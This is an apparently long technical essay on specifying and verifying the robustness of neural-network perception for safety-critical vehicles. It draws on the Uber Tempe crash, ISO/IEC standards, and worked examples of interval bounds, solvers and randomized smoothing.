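Video provides small changes between images that occur naturally. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took 57,897 frames from two video collections and obtained 3,139 sets of similar images after people checked which frames looked alike. They compared classifiers' accuracy on single frames with their accuracy when they also had to be right on similar frames nearby. The median classifier lost 16 percentage points on one collection and 10 on the other. Three detectors lost a median of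 14 points on a standard 100-point score, and they made errors in locating objects as well as in identifying them.

These networks are several years old, but engineers still have to design around the problem. *Albireo* (2026), which describes a system for detecting objects in video on small computers, uses the term "detector flicker" for cases where an object is still visible but its confidence score falls below the threshold in the next frame. If the software deletes the object after one missed frame and waits for several new detections before reporting it again, the object is absent from the output for all of those frames. The system therefore keeps a confirmed object through up to two consecutive misses. When the developers allowed five or eight, accuracy fell because the system kept reporting objects at outdated positions.

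Drone footage gives a larger but less clear-cut figure. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) tested three systems that label every pixel, for example as road or vegetation. Between consecutive sampled frames, 16 to 29 per cent of pixels changed label. The drone's movement could have caused much of this, so for one system the study used depth measurements to match points on the ground between frames. With this correction, the share of changed labels, averaged over five scenes, fell only from 30 to 26 per cent.

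A detector's predictions can be wrong without flickering from frame to frame. *Instant Video Models* (2025) defines stability over time by how little predictions for adjacent frames differ, and robustness by how correct predictions remain when the images are degraded. A detector that never reports anyone is perfectly stable by the first definition, even though it misses every person.

Accuracy can also hide instability. *TIVS* (2026) asked a model 64 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture, then reordered the pieces into which the model had encoded each picture and asked again. The model answered 50 questions correctly (78.1 per cent) both times, but two correct answers had become wrong and two wrong ones had become correct. In a larger run of 192 questions, rounding the encoded values to 8 bits, a common way to save memory, changed seven answers but reduced the number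 of correct ones by only one. A developer who compares only total accuracy before and after such an update will miss most of the changes.

### Changing labels before the Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reported that she was crossing outside a crosswalk and that the automated driving system was active (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

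The investigators' findings show how changing labels can contribute to a death. *Blind Spot*, a summary of the findings, puts the first radar detection at 5.6 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that for the next five seconds the system alternated between the labels "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object". To work out where something is heading, software needs at least two positions that it attributes to the same object. Uber's system restarted its tracking whenever the label changed, so it did not recognise that Herzberg was moving into the car's path. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reported that the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. By then the car could no longer brake in time.

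The crash is weaker evidence of how sharply a network reacts to small changes. The system combined radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and a camera, and its data changed considerably as the car approached. Its designers had also made it unable to label anyone outside a crosswalk as a pedestrian, so the correct label was unavailable. The safety driver was watching a video, according to Fortune (2019), and Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in braking system. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

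### Why pixel distance misleads

To infer that a network will handle an untested image as it handled a tested one, a tester needs a measure of how alike the two images are. The two obvious measures, the largest change in any pixel and the straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), do not match what a person would call similar. The table gives both measures for three changes to a 32 by 32 grey image with brightness levels from 0 to 255.

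| Change | Largest pixel change | Straight-line distance | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a person who covers 24 pixels and is 8 levels darker than the wall behind | 8 | 39 | Changes |
| Brighten the whole picture by 10 levels | 10 | 320 | Stays the same |
| Move a pattern of one-pixel black and white stripes sideways by one pixel | 255 | 8,160 | Stays the same |

By either measure, removing a dimly lit person is the smallest of the three changes, although it is the only one that should alter the output. Moving the stripes produces the largest possible distance between two such images, yet most people would not notice the change.

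A correct perception system therefore has to change its answer sharply in some places, just as a correct solution to the knapsack problem does. If an engineer required the same label for all images within 8 levels of each other, the yard vehicle would have to ignore the person by the wall. Reducing the limit to one or two levels avoids this contradiction, but the requirement then covers little more than faint sensor noise.

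### What assessors can make of the standard methods

An assessor still has to decide how much evidence equivalence classes and boundary values provide about a neural network. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469, Annex A calls both methods applicable to AI, but clause 9.2.3 explains why they may achieve little. Testers of ordinary software design some tests from the problem description and others from the program's structure, and the description and structure partly correspond. Most AI built from data lacks this correspondence, and the report concludes that many existing techniques are "not efficiently applicable or even not effective at all".

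The two passages are compatible if "applicable" means only that a tester can carry out the method. The annex supports this reading when it describes structural coverage as applicable to the code that describes the model, but adds that adequate coverage of the input space can be difficult to achieve. In an example about a car's camera network, the same document lists two questions for developers to address: whether the network can interpolate across its input domain, and whether small disturbances can change its output. A tester who infers the result for a whole class from one image assumes that the network can interpolate and that small disturbances won't change its output.

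Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, says more bluntly that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings nobody can analyse. He adds that courts and other organisations treat even non-binding technical reports as guidance on the state of practice. They may therefore give an unexplained "applicable" in a table more weight than it deserves. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (2019), a literature review, is closer to the annex's position. It found that the main testing activities of IEC 61508 are still valid for neural networks, but found no comprehensive criteria for deciding when a network has been tested enough.

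The standards for cars leave a similar gap. Pavlitska and colleagues note that neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 explicitly mentions neural networks. Salay and colleagues therefore sorted the ISO 26262 techniques for single software units into those that work unchanged, those that need adapting and those that make no sense for a trained model, such as the rule against using a variable name twice. About 40 per cent fell into the last group. Most of the highly recommended techniques that still worked unchanged belonged to the lower integrity levels, where less is at stake.

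Salay and Czarnecki later calculated how much of the standard's verification and testing survives under different conditions. They gave each method a weight of 2 if the standard highly recommends it at a given ASIL and 1 if it recommends it. They then divided the weight of the usable methods by the total and averaged over the four ASILs:

| | Verification methods usable | Testing methods usable |
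|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, but people cannot interpret the software | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Almost all the testing methods can still be used on a network that nobody can interpret, provided someone can specify what it should do. Salay and Czarnecki call equivalence classes and boundary values directly applicable given a partial specification, such as the rule that anything eight feet tall or more is not a pedestrian. But the score of 0.97 measures only how many methods a developer can carry out.

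Salay and Czarnecki also point out that ISO 26262 treats every failed test of a software unit as serious, whereas trained models normally fail some of their tests. Suppose the yard vehicle's network detects 990 of 1,000 people in the class "adult standing in daylight". The class then contains both successes and failures, so it isn't homogeneous in Hamlet and Taylor's sense, and one passed test doesn't show that the network would pass the others in the class. The tester knows this from the test results, without any argument about continuity.

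*Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) builds this uncertainty into its method. Experts sort images by categories such as time of day and whether there is a vehicle ahead. Images with the same combination of categories form a class, and the network demonstrates "believed equivalence" if all test images in a class get the same evaluation, for example "detection correct". The belief lasts until a new test in that class gives a different result. Developers then either correct the network or, if they consider it to be working as intended, divide the class.

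Cheng and Yan give the example of a white trailer that the network misses in heavy snow. Developers could add a category for snow and separate white vehicles from others. All the tests in each class might then give the same result again, but the tests of white vehicles in snow could all fail, so refining the classes would document the weakness without removing it.

The definition is also easy to satisfy. A class with only one test always meets it, because no second result can contradict the first. After a contradiction, developers can always put the image that caused it in a new class by itself. Hamlet and Taylor had the same complaint about ordinary software. Cheng and Yan try to avoid single-image classes by making small changes to the new image and drawing the class boundary so that the changed versions stay in the same class as the image.

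Their account is a more accurate description of what class tests establish than the word "applicable". A class that has passed thousands of varied tests deserves more confidence than one that has passed two, but believing that the inputs in a class are equivalent does not determine how much more. *Safe AI* (2022), a survey of ways to assure such systems, similarly describes testing in general as effective at finding defects in neural networks, but says it is unclear how to build a convincing safety argument from the results.

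### Two replies in defence of the inference

Defenders of testing can object that 10^1431 counts mostly meaningless static, and that real images fill only a small part of pixel space. This is a strong objection to the calculation. The earlier count of freight-yard scenes used eight factors, such as distance, posture and lighting. If 25 values of each were enough, about 1.5 × 10^11 tests (25^8) would cover every combination. A simulator that renders a thousand images a second would finish in about five years.

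But the tester would again need a limit on how fast the error can change, and cannot get one from tests. Some factors, such as clothing and background, have no natural scale for measuring a small change. The eight factors also leave out noise, dirt on the lens and image compression, which alter pixels without changing the scene. Above all, classifiers gave different answers to the video frames that Shankar and colleagues collected, even though these were real images that people had judged to be alike. Considering only real images reduces the number of tests but does not guarantee that a classifier will behave regularly between them.

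The other reply is that developers can train a network to be smoother. The Bureau of Indian Standards report suggests smaller models, because large ones can be excessively sensitive, along with several forms of robust training. In adversarial training, a program searches for the most damaging change d to each training image, up to a size limit r, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed image. The average loss that training tries to lower becomes

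(1/N) Σ max ℓ(f_w(x_i + d), y_i), where the maximum is over all d no larger than r

This can make a network more stable against the changes included in training. However, the formula covers only the N training images and one kind of change, and the search may miss the worst d. The stability may not extend to other images. Azulay and Weiss found that training on shifted copies made networks insensitive to shifts only for images very similar to typical training images. Building this insensitivity into the network's structure worked better in the *Alias-Free ViT* experiment, although a random whole-pixel shift still changed the label the network gave to about one image in 125.

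The task also limits how smooth a correct network can be. The pictures of the dimly lit person and the bare wall differ by at most 8 levels in any pixel, so an image halfway between them is at most 4 levels from each. If the network labeled both pictures correctly under every change of up to 4 levels per pixel, it would have to label the halfway image both "person" and "no person". Its guaranteed distance around at least one of the pictures must therefore be less than 4 levels, however developers train it. Brightening the whole picture by 10 levels should leave the answer unchanged, but a guarantee based on pixel distance cannot cover that change for both pictures. Engineers who want the network to tolerate this brightening have to specify it as a change in brightness, because a limit of 10 levels per pixel would also allow changes that should alter the answer.

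## Stating the input domain and the required behaviour

"Detect every person" states the purpose of the yard vehicle's network but is too vague to test. It doesn't specify how far away the person may be, how much of the body must be visible, how accurate the reported position must be or how soon the network must report it. Engineers have to decide these points before they can call an output wrong, and they can get many of the answers from the hazard analysis. For instance, the vehicle has to stop for people within 20 m, so the requirement need not cover someone 80 m away.

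### Bounding the conditions

The yard's operational design domain uses terms such as "dense fog", but the network receives only pixels. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at Bosch (2023) argue in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that no description can define the domain at the level of pixels. They recommend describing the domain in ordinary terms and using the description to plan data collection. Recordings made in varied real conditions then also capture details that nobody listed.

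ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), requires developers to define a domain by clearly stated attributes and recommends setting limits for them. In its face detection example, a face must measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, and more than 70 per cent of it must typically be visible. The yard vehicle's developers could write the following list, with illustrative numbers.

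| Attribute | Limits of the domain | Effect of a change on the correct output |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the person | 2 to 20 m | The reported distance changes |
| Posture | Standing, walking or crouching | None |
| Visible part of the body | 70 to 100 per cent | None |
| Light on the ground | 20 to 100,000 lux | None |
| Dirt on the lens | Up to 5 per cent of its area | None |

Cases outside these limits can still occur in the yard, even though the requirement does not cover them. A worker with only their legs visible beneath a trailer falls outside the 70 per cent limit but is in just as much danger. The developers have to protect that worker in some other way, such as by requiring a lower speed beside trailers.

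### Perturbation sets and tolerances

A perturbation set P(x) contains all the altered versions of an image x for which engineers want to examine the output. They can derive it from the attributes, because a small change in an attribute turns one image in the domain into another. For changes in brightness and contrast, they might write

P(x) = { a·x + b : 0.9 ≤ a ≤ 1.1 and −10 ≤ b ≤ 10 }

A pixel value of 100 can become anything from 80 to 120, but the same a and b apply to every pixel. The dimly lit person who was 8 levels darker than the wall therefore remains at least 7.2 levels darker before rounding, so it is fair to expect the network to report that person in every version.

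The camera records nothing above 255, which creates one exception. If the wall has the value 250 and the person 242, multiplying by 1.1 takes both to 255, and the person can no longer be distinguished from the wall. The engineers have to exclude such versions from the set.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft of Part 3 of the same series, describes two ways to find perturbations. Developers can break the domain down into weather, lighting and road conditions, or they can start from failures in the field and look for changes that nobody had listed. The draft requires them to evaluate perturbations separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations. A network that handles dusk and a dirty lens separately might still fail when they occur together.

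Developers must also set tolerances before the assessment, since otherwise they could choose whatever limit the network meets. The draft lets them wait until the development stage and then consider a baseline measurement of performance. This is a weaker basis for a safety requirement, because a baseline measures what a network can do rather than the performance needed to control the hazard.

In the yard, the tolerance for distance errors can come from the braking code. If the network overestimates the distance, the vehicle brakes late, whereas an underestimate only makes it stop early. The developers could allow overestimates of up to 1 m and underestimates of up to 3 m. The code must then trigger braking at a reported distance of 21 m instead of 20 m, and the vehicle will sometimes stop for people almost 24 m away.

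### Four properties of a network's behaviour

ISO/IEC 24029-2 defines four properties that engineers can require of a network: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. Engineers can express each as a formula in several ways, and the formulas below suit the yard vehicle.

Stability means that the output stays the same when the input changes:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in P(x)

If the network detects a person in a photograph, it must also detect that person in every brighter or darker version in the specified set. Algorithms can prove that some networks meet this requirement for some images. Engineers can also look for the largest set of changes that leaves the output the same, which ISO/IEC (2021) calls the maximum stable space.

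A stable output can be consistently wrong. If the network labels a crouching worker "pallet" at every brightness, it satisfies the formula. The ISO/IEC standard therefore notes that a stability criterion depends on knowing the expected output. Where y is the correct answer, the safety requirement becomes

f(x′) = y for every x′ in P(x)

Suppose the network labels 980 of 1,000 test images correctly, and 950 of those labels are stable. Of the 20 wrong labels, 15 are also stable. A report of "96.5 per cent stable" would include these 15 images, which the network gets wrong at every brightness. They may be the most dangerous errors, because a stable miss is likely to persist until the vehicle reaches the worker, while an unstable one may disappear in the next video frame.

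The formula is also local, meaning it concerns one image and its altered versions. In ISO/IEC's example, a network keeps the label "car" for every rotation of a photograph by up to 5 degrees, but this guarantees nothing about other photographs. A global property holds for all inputs, but no classifier with a decision boundary can satisfy the simplest form of global stability.

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) describes a definition that avoids this problem by adding an output that means "not robust here". For any two images within a set distance of each other, the classifier must give both the same label or give the extra output for at least one. The yard vehicle could stop whenever this output appears. But a network that always gave it would also satisfy the definition, and the vehicle would never move, so the developers would have to limit how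 often it may appear.

Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes. It suits numerical outputs, such as the estimated distance d:

|d(x′) − d(x)| ≤ 0.5 m for every x′ in P(x)

This limits the effect of brightness on the estimate. Other changes carry information, and the output should respond to them. If a person moves from 15 m to 14 m, an estimate that stays at 15 m is dangerous. A note in the published standard says that a more sensitive network is "less likely" to change its outputs when input changes are informative, which contradicts the definition it accompanies. The corresponding note in ISO/IEC's 2022 draft described sensitivity as responding to informative changes, so the published wording is probably a mistake.

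Relevance ranks the parts of an input by their influence on the output. One way to measure the influence of a region A is to cover it and record how far the score s for "person" falls:

R_A(x) = s(x) − s(x with A covered)

One requirement could be that covering the person lowers the score more than covering any other region of the same size. Suppose the score is 4.0, and falls to 3.5 if the engineers cover the person but to 1.0 if they cover a painted walkway nearby. The network is then relying mainly on the walkway and may miss people elsewhere. Abrecht and colleagues mention a real case where a network wrongly relied on context and labelled a monkey as a person after someone pasted a guitar onto the picture.

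It is harder to set a pass criterion for relevance because, according to the ISO/IEC draft, each analysis applies to a single input and people have to interpret the result subjectively. Relevance analysis is more useful for finding out why a network fails than for approving one.

Reachability concerns whether a machine that acts on the network's outputs can get into a forbidden state. Let z_t be the positions and speeds in the yard at frame t, F the rule by which they change, and B the set of forbidden states:

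z_(t+1) = F(z_t, f(image of z_t)), and z_t must never be in B

Suppose a person steps out 12 m ahead of the vehicle and stands still, and the set B of forbidden states contains every state in which the gap between them is less than 2 m. The vehicle travels at 15 km/h, or 4.17 m/s, and needs 8.7 m to stop when braking at 1 m/s². Its camera takes ten frames a second. If the network first reports the person in the fourth frame, 0.3 seconds after the first, the vehicle has already covered 1.25 m and stops about 2.07 m from the person. If the report comes one frame later, it stops about 1.65 m away. Ignoring delays in the computer and brakes, three successive misses are therefore harmless, but a fourth leads to a forbidden state.

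### Criteria for the data

A requirement must also specify which data will show that the network meets it. Clause 9.3.3 of ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, sets four criteria for this data and links them to the hazard analysis. The last column applies each criterion to the hazard of the yard vehicle hitting a crouching worker.

| | Criterion | Question for the yard |
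|---|---|---|
| a | Every safety-relevant scenario has corresponding data | Are there any images of crouching workers? |
| b | Test data cover all reasonable variations of the situations that cause the risk | Do they include rain, floodlighting and partly hidden workers? |
| c | Data are large and diverse enough for complete coverage of the trained system's possible states | Are there enough images of each variation? |
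| d | Results are stable across inputs that a human analyst would group together | Does the network treat all workers crouching in daylight alike? |

For criterion b, the report advises developers to look for unintended patterns in the other attributes. If every crouching worker in the data wears an orange vest, the tests reveal little about those in grey. Developers can restore the balance by collecting or simulating more images, or by removing some. A camera network cannot meet criterion c literally, so assessors can at most check coverage of the listed attributes. The report suggests basing the amount of test data partly on how reliably the system must reduce the risk.

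Criterion d goes beyond a perturbation set. A formula can brighten a photograph, but it cannot turn one crouching worker into another with a different build and jacket, although a person would see the two as the same case. If G is a group of such images, the network must give

f(x) = f(x′) for all x and x′ in G

People may disagree about which images belong in a group, so developers could have several people sort the images independently and use the groups they agree on. Developers also have to check that the network's answers are correct, because a network that misses every worker in a group still satisfies the formula.

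Much of the evidence the report lists for criterion d, such as using smaller models, makes stability more likely but doesn't measure it. More direct evidence comes from measuring how much an input can change before the output changes, which the report calls an emerging discipline, and from searching for inputs that disrupt the result.

### Conditions that nobody can write in pixels

Developers can define a condition such as "crouching worker" by human judgement, by a set of labelled examples, or by training a second network to recognise it.

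Human performance can set the limits of a perturbation set. The yard vehicle's developers could show volunteers progressively darker photographs and find that, at 30 per cent of the original brightness, the volunteers still spot the person in 99 per cent of them. The network would then have to report the person at every brightness level down to 30 per cent. This gives a reason for the limit, but the result depends on the screen and on how long the volunteers may look. The test also cannot supply the required failure rate, because a human miss rate of one photograph in a hundred does not support a target of one missed encounter in ten million.

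Specifying behaviour with labelled examples requires no such experiment. The ISO/IEC draft explains that in statistical assessments, the data define the kind of change being tested. It describes pairs of inputs that differ only in that change, such as the same wall with and without a dimly lit person. But Abrecht and colleagues point out that labels depend on instructions that people write and may misjudge. If annotators overlook five of 1,000 people, a network that overlooks the same five gets a perfect score. Examples also leave much of the required behaviour unspecified, since two networks can perform equally well on them and still have quite different weaknesses.

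Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, tried the third approach on a network that Audi had developed. The network takes a camera image and computes the next point and direction for a car to follow. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends to the right, the network never suggests steering far left", but could not express "bends to the right" as a condition on pixels.

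They therefore trained a small classifier h to recognise the condition. It reads the values n that the main network computes in a layer near its output, and people label the training images. The proof then ignores the pixels and everything before that layer. It looks for any values n such that

h(n) = 1 and the remaining layers turn n into a forbidden output

If no such values exist, the network is safe whenever h recognises the condition correctly. Cheng and colleagues considered only values within the range seen in training, to exclude those that no road image would produce. If a neuron's value had varied between −0.1 and 0.6 in training, the proof covered that interval, and a runtime monitor had to warn whenever the value left it.

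Using data from a section of the German A9 motorway, they proved that under these conditions the network never suggests steering far left in a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on, and suspected that the network itself was the cause. For some other conditions, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, the classifier did little better than chance. They explain that layers near the output tend to discard information that the output does not need.

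Cheng and colleagues explicitly assume that if h is right about every training image, it is right about every possible input. This is the same inference from tested to untested cases that the proof was meant to replace. Suppose the assumption fails, and that among 10,000 images from the road, 1,000 show a right-hand bend and h misses 20 of them. The proof does not cover those 20 images, because it covers only inputs for which h answers yes. If h wrongly answers yes on a straight road, the proof merely covers more than it needs to. Cheng and colleagues call the share of all images that are missed bends γ, here 0.002, and conclude that the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, or 99.8 per cent, provided that the network's outputs are safe for the training images.

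An image that the proof leaves out may still produce a safe output. But h reads values from the main network, so if that network mistakes a bend for a straight road, h may well do the same, and the gaps in the proof could then coincide with the network's errors. The runtime monitor might not help, because all the values could lie within their usual ranges. Developers would also have to estimate γ from tests, and a γ of 0.002 is 20,000 times the yard vehicle's permitted share of missed encounters.

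### Three requirements for the yard vehicle

The requirements below apply within the stated domain, and all their numbers are illustrative.

1. *The vehicle fails to stop because the light has changed.* In each test image of a person 2 to 20 m away with at least 70 per cent of the body visible, the network must report the person in every version a·x + b, with a from 0.9 to 1.1 and b from −10 to 10. Versions in which more than 1 per cent of the person's pixels reach 0 or 255 do not count. Two independent annotators decide whether a person is present. At least 99 per cent of the images must pass, and developers must investigate every failure.
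2. *The vehicle brakes late because it places the person too far away.* In the same original images, the reported distance must not exceed a laser measurement by more than 0.5 m or fall short of it by more than 2.5 m. No permitted change of brightness may alter it by more than 0.5 m. At least 99 per cent of the images must pass.
3. *The vehicle hits someone who steps out from behind a trailer.* If a person becomes at least 70 per cent visible 12 to 20 m ahead while the vehicle travels at up to 15 km/h, the network must report the person in at least one of the first four frames. It may fail in fewer than one in ten million such encounters.

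The two limits in the second requirement add up to the 1 m overestimate that the braking code allows for. The SIL 2 target applies only to the third requirement, because the first two are stated in terms of images rather than encounters. The vehicle will usually recover in the next frame if the 1 per cent of images that may fail are scattered, but it may not if they come from the same few encounters. The third requirement also shows that perception cannot help when someone steps out 8 m ahead, because the vehicle needs 8.7 m to stop even if the report is immediate.

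A poor requirement might read: "The system shall robustly detect pedestrians with 99 per cent accuracy in all weather, even if pixels change by up to 10 levels." "All weather" includes the snow and dense fog that the domain excludes, and "robustly" is not defined in a way that can be tested. The accuracy could be measured over frames, people or encounters. If only one frame in a hundred shows a person, a network that never reports anyone is right in 99 per cent of frames. An average also gives a pedestrian at 80 m the same weight as one at 8 m, a fault that Abrecht and colleagues find in standard performance measures.

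The limit on pixel changes also makes the requirement contradictory, because it allows changes large enough to turn the dimly lit person into bare wall. Developers could claim to meet the requirement only by leaving such pictures out of the tests or counting them among the 1 per cent of permitted errors.

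## Proving that the output is stable around a given input

The yard vehicle's first requirement covers every version a·x + b of a test image within the allowed ranges of brightness and contrast. A tester could try a thousand combinations of a and b, and the network might still miss the person at a combination in between. Verification tools calculate limits on the output that hold for the whole perturbation set. They handle one image at a time, and tighter limits take more computing time.

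A network with two inputs is small enough to verify by hand:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)

h2 = max(0, x1 + x2)

y = h2 − h1

Let y be the amount by which the score for "person" exceeds the score for "background". The original input is x1 = 1.0 and x2 = 0.5, which gives y = 1.0. Each input may change by up to 0.1, so x1 lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x2 between 0.4 and 0.6. The developers want some margin, so they require y to be at least 0.65 throughout these ranges.

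### Interval bounds

The simplest method is to work out the smallest and largest value that each quantity can take:

- x1 − x2 lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, and so does h1.
- x1 + x2 lies between 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7, and so does h2.
- y is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6.

No permitted input can push y below 0.6, so the label stays "person". The calculation does not prove that y stays at or above the required 0.65, although this may still be true. It combines the smallest h2, which needs x1 = 0.9, with the largest h1, which needs x1 = 1.1, and x1 cannot have both values at once.

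Splitting the range of x1 in half reduces this error. For x1 between 0.9 and 1.0, y is at least 1.3 − 0.6 = 0.7. For x1 between 1.0 and 1.1, it is at least 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7. The two halves cover every permitted input, so these bounds prove the requirement. The true minimum is 0.8. With pieces of width w, the method gives a lower bound of 0.8 − w, so proving that y is at least 0.79 would take 20 pieces.

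Computing interval bounds takes about as much work as running the network twice, but the errors build up from layer to layer, and in a deep network the ranges often become too wide to prove anything. Splitting the input ranges helps only if the network has few input values, because halving the range of every value in a 32 by 32 grey image would create 2^1024 pieces.

### Linear relaxations

Keeping formulas instead of ranges avoids using two values of x1 at once. In the example, x1 − x2 never falls below 0.3, so taking the maximum with zero has no effect and h1 is x1 − x2. Similarly, h2 is x1 + x2. Subtracting h1 from h2 gives y = 2·x2, which has a true minimum of 0.8, found without splitting.

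Matters are less simple if the input z of a neuron can be negative or positive, because max(0, z) then has a kink. If z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, three straight lines enclose it:

max(0, z) ≥ 0, max(0, z) ≥ z, and max(0, z) ≤ u·(z − l) / (u − l)

Suppose x1 may range from 0.3 to 0.7 instead. Then x1 − x2 lies between −0.3 and 0.3, and the upper line gives h1 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.15. Since h2 still equals x1 + x2,

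y ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.5·(x1 − x2) − 0.15 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.15

The right-hand side is smallest at x1 = 0.3 and x2 = 0.4, where it equals 0.6. Interval bounds would give only 0.4, and the true minimum is 0.7. The remaining error comes from the upper line, which overestimates h1 near the kink.

Linear relaxations take longer than intervals to compute, but graphics processors can compute them for networks with millions of weights. Both methods are sound, meaning they never prove a false statement if the arithmetic is exact, but incomplete, meaning they can fail to prove a true one.

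### Exact solvers

An exact solver looks for a permitted input that violates the requirement, here one for which y is below 0.65. If none exists, the requirement holds. Otherwise the solver returns such an input as a counterexample, and the developers can run it through the network to see the failure.

One family of solvers, called satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions has a solution. For each ReLU neuron with input z and output h, either z is at least zero and h = z, or z is at most zero and h = 0. The solver picks one of these alternatives for each neuron, checks whether the resulting conditions have a solution, and tries another combination if they don't.

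A mixed-integer solver turns the alternatives into a switch s that is either 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s, h ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

These conditions force h = z when s = 1 and h = 0 when s = 0. The solver then minimises y over all inputs and switch settings. In the example with the wider range, y is at least 0.8 when the switch for h1 is on and at least 0.7 when it is off, so the solver returns 0.7.

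Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, were early to apply an SMT solver to image classifiers. Because nobody can formally specify what a picture shows, they asked only whether the classifier's label stays the same throughout a region around one image, where a person would give every image the same label. They divided the region into finite steps, which suits images because pixel values are already discrete. An exhaustive search will then find any misclassification for the chosen kinds of change, as long as no other label occurs between neighbouring steps. They concede that searching in the smallest possible steps is impractical.

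Exact verification is difficult because neurons can be on or off in so many combinations. If 30 neurons can each be either on or off within the perturbation set, there are over a billion combinations, and each further neuron doubles the number. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, therefore describe exact methods as sound and complete but unable to verify large networks.

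### Branch-and-bound

Most of the leading tools now combine linear relaxations with case splitting. A tool first computes a bound for the whole perturbation set and stops if that bound proves the output is stable. Otherwise it splits the problem into two cases, computes a bound for each, and keeps splitting only the cases where the bound is still too low.

Splitting on a neuron is often more useful than splitting an input. For x1 between 0.3 and 0.7, the relaxation gave a lower bound of 0.6 on y, which is too low to prove that y is at least 0.65. The tool can split on h1 by treating x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≤ x2 separately. In the first case h1 = x1 − x2, so y = 2·x2, which is at least 0.8. In the second h1 = 0, so y = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.7. Because y is linear in each case, these bounds are exact, and one split proves the requirement.

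Branch-and-bound can answer every question about such networks, given unlimited time and exact arithmetic. In the worst case it takes as long as trying all combinations, so users set a time limit and accept that some questions will go unanswered.

### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Developers can also design a network so that stability is easy to calculate. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all layers usually gives a bound too high to be useful, but training can hold each layer's constant at 1 or less. The product is then at most 1, regardless of the number of layers.

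Let m be the gap between the two highest scores for an image, and L a Lipschitz constant that holds for every score. If the image moves a distance r, each score changes by at most L·r and the gap by at most 2·L·r. The label therefore cannot change within the certified radius

r = m / (2L)

With L = 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.2, the radius is 0.4. Computing it takes one run of the network and one division, so a machine can do it for every frame it records in use. The yard vehicle could stop whenever the radius falls below a set limit, which would implement the extra answer "not robust here" described earlier.

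A program that certifies robustness can itself contain errors. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier that computes a network's Lipschitz bounds once and then checks each output against them, and gives a machine-checked proof that the certifier is correct. While building it, the developers found faults in the design and code of earlier certifiers that could make their guarantees false.

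A slowly changing network also has trouble distinguishing pictures that differ only faintly. The pictures of the dimly lit person and the bare wall are 39 brightness levels apart in straight-line distance, or 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. With L = 1, each score can differ by at most 0.15 between the two pictures, so the network cannot give a clear answer for both.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing works for a network of any size or design, because it needs only the network's answers. Software adds random noise to each pixel value, runs the network on many noisy copies of the image and reports the most frequent label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the network labels a noisy copy "person" with probability at least p_A, and p_A is above one half, the most frequent label stays "person" for every image within the straight-line distance

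R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p_A = 0.99 it is 2.33, so σ = 0.25 gives R = 0.58.

The formula comes from the worst possible network, which outputs "person" on one side of a flat boundary and something else on the other. If 99 per cent of the noisy copies fall on the "person" side, the boundary lies 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the image. If the image moves straight towards the boundary, "person" keeps its majority until the image reaches it. No other arrangement of the two outputs lets the majority change sooner.

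The distance of 0.58 combines the changes to all pixels, so it allows only a small change to each pixel when the whole image changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and changing all of them by d gives a distance of d × √150,528, or about 388 × d. If values range from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.58 allows a uniform change of only 0.0015, which is about 0.4 of one brightness level out of 255. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a uniform change of one level, the smallest that the camera can record.

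More noise extends the radius but makes the pictures harder to recognise. The noise in this example already has a standard deviation of 64 levels. To cover a uniform change of 10 levels at the same p_A, the standard deviation would have to be about 6.5 times the camera's brightness range.

The developers can do better by randomising the change they care about. If the software adds the same random offset to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 10 levels, the same argument in one dimension gives a radius of 23 brightness levels. This assumes that no pixel reaches the limits of the scale, and the guarantee doesn't cover changes that affect pixels differently.

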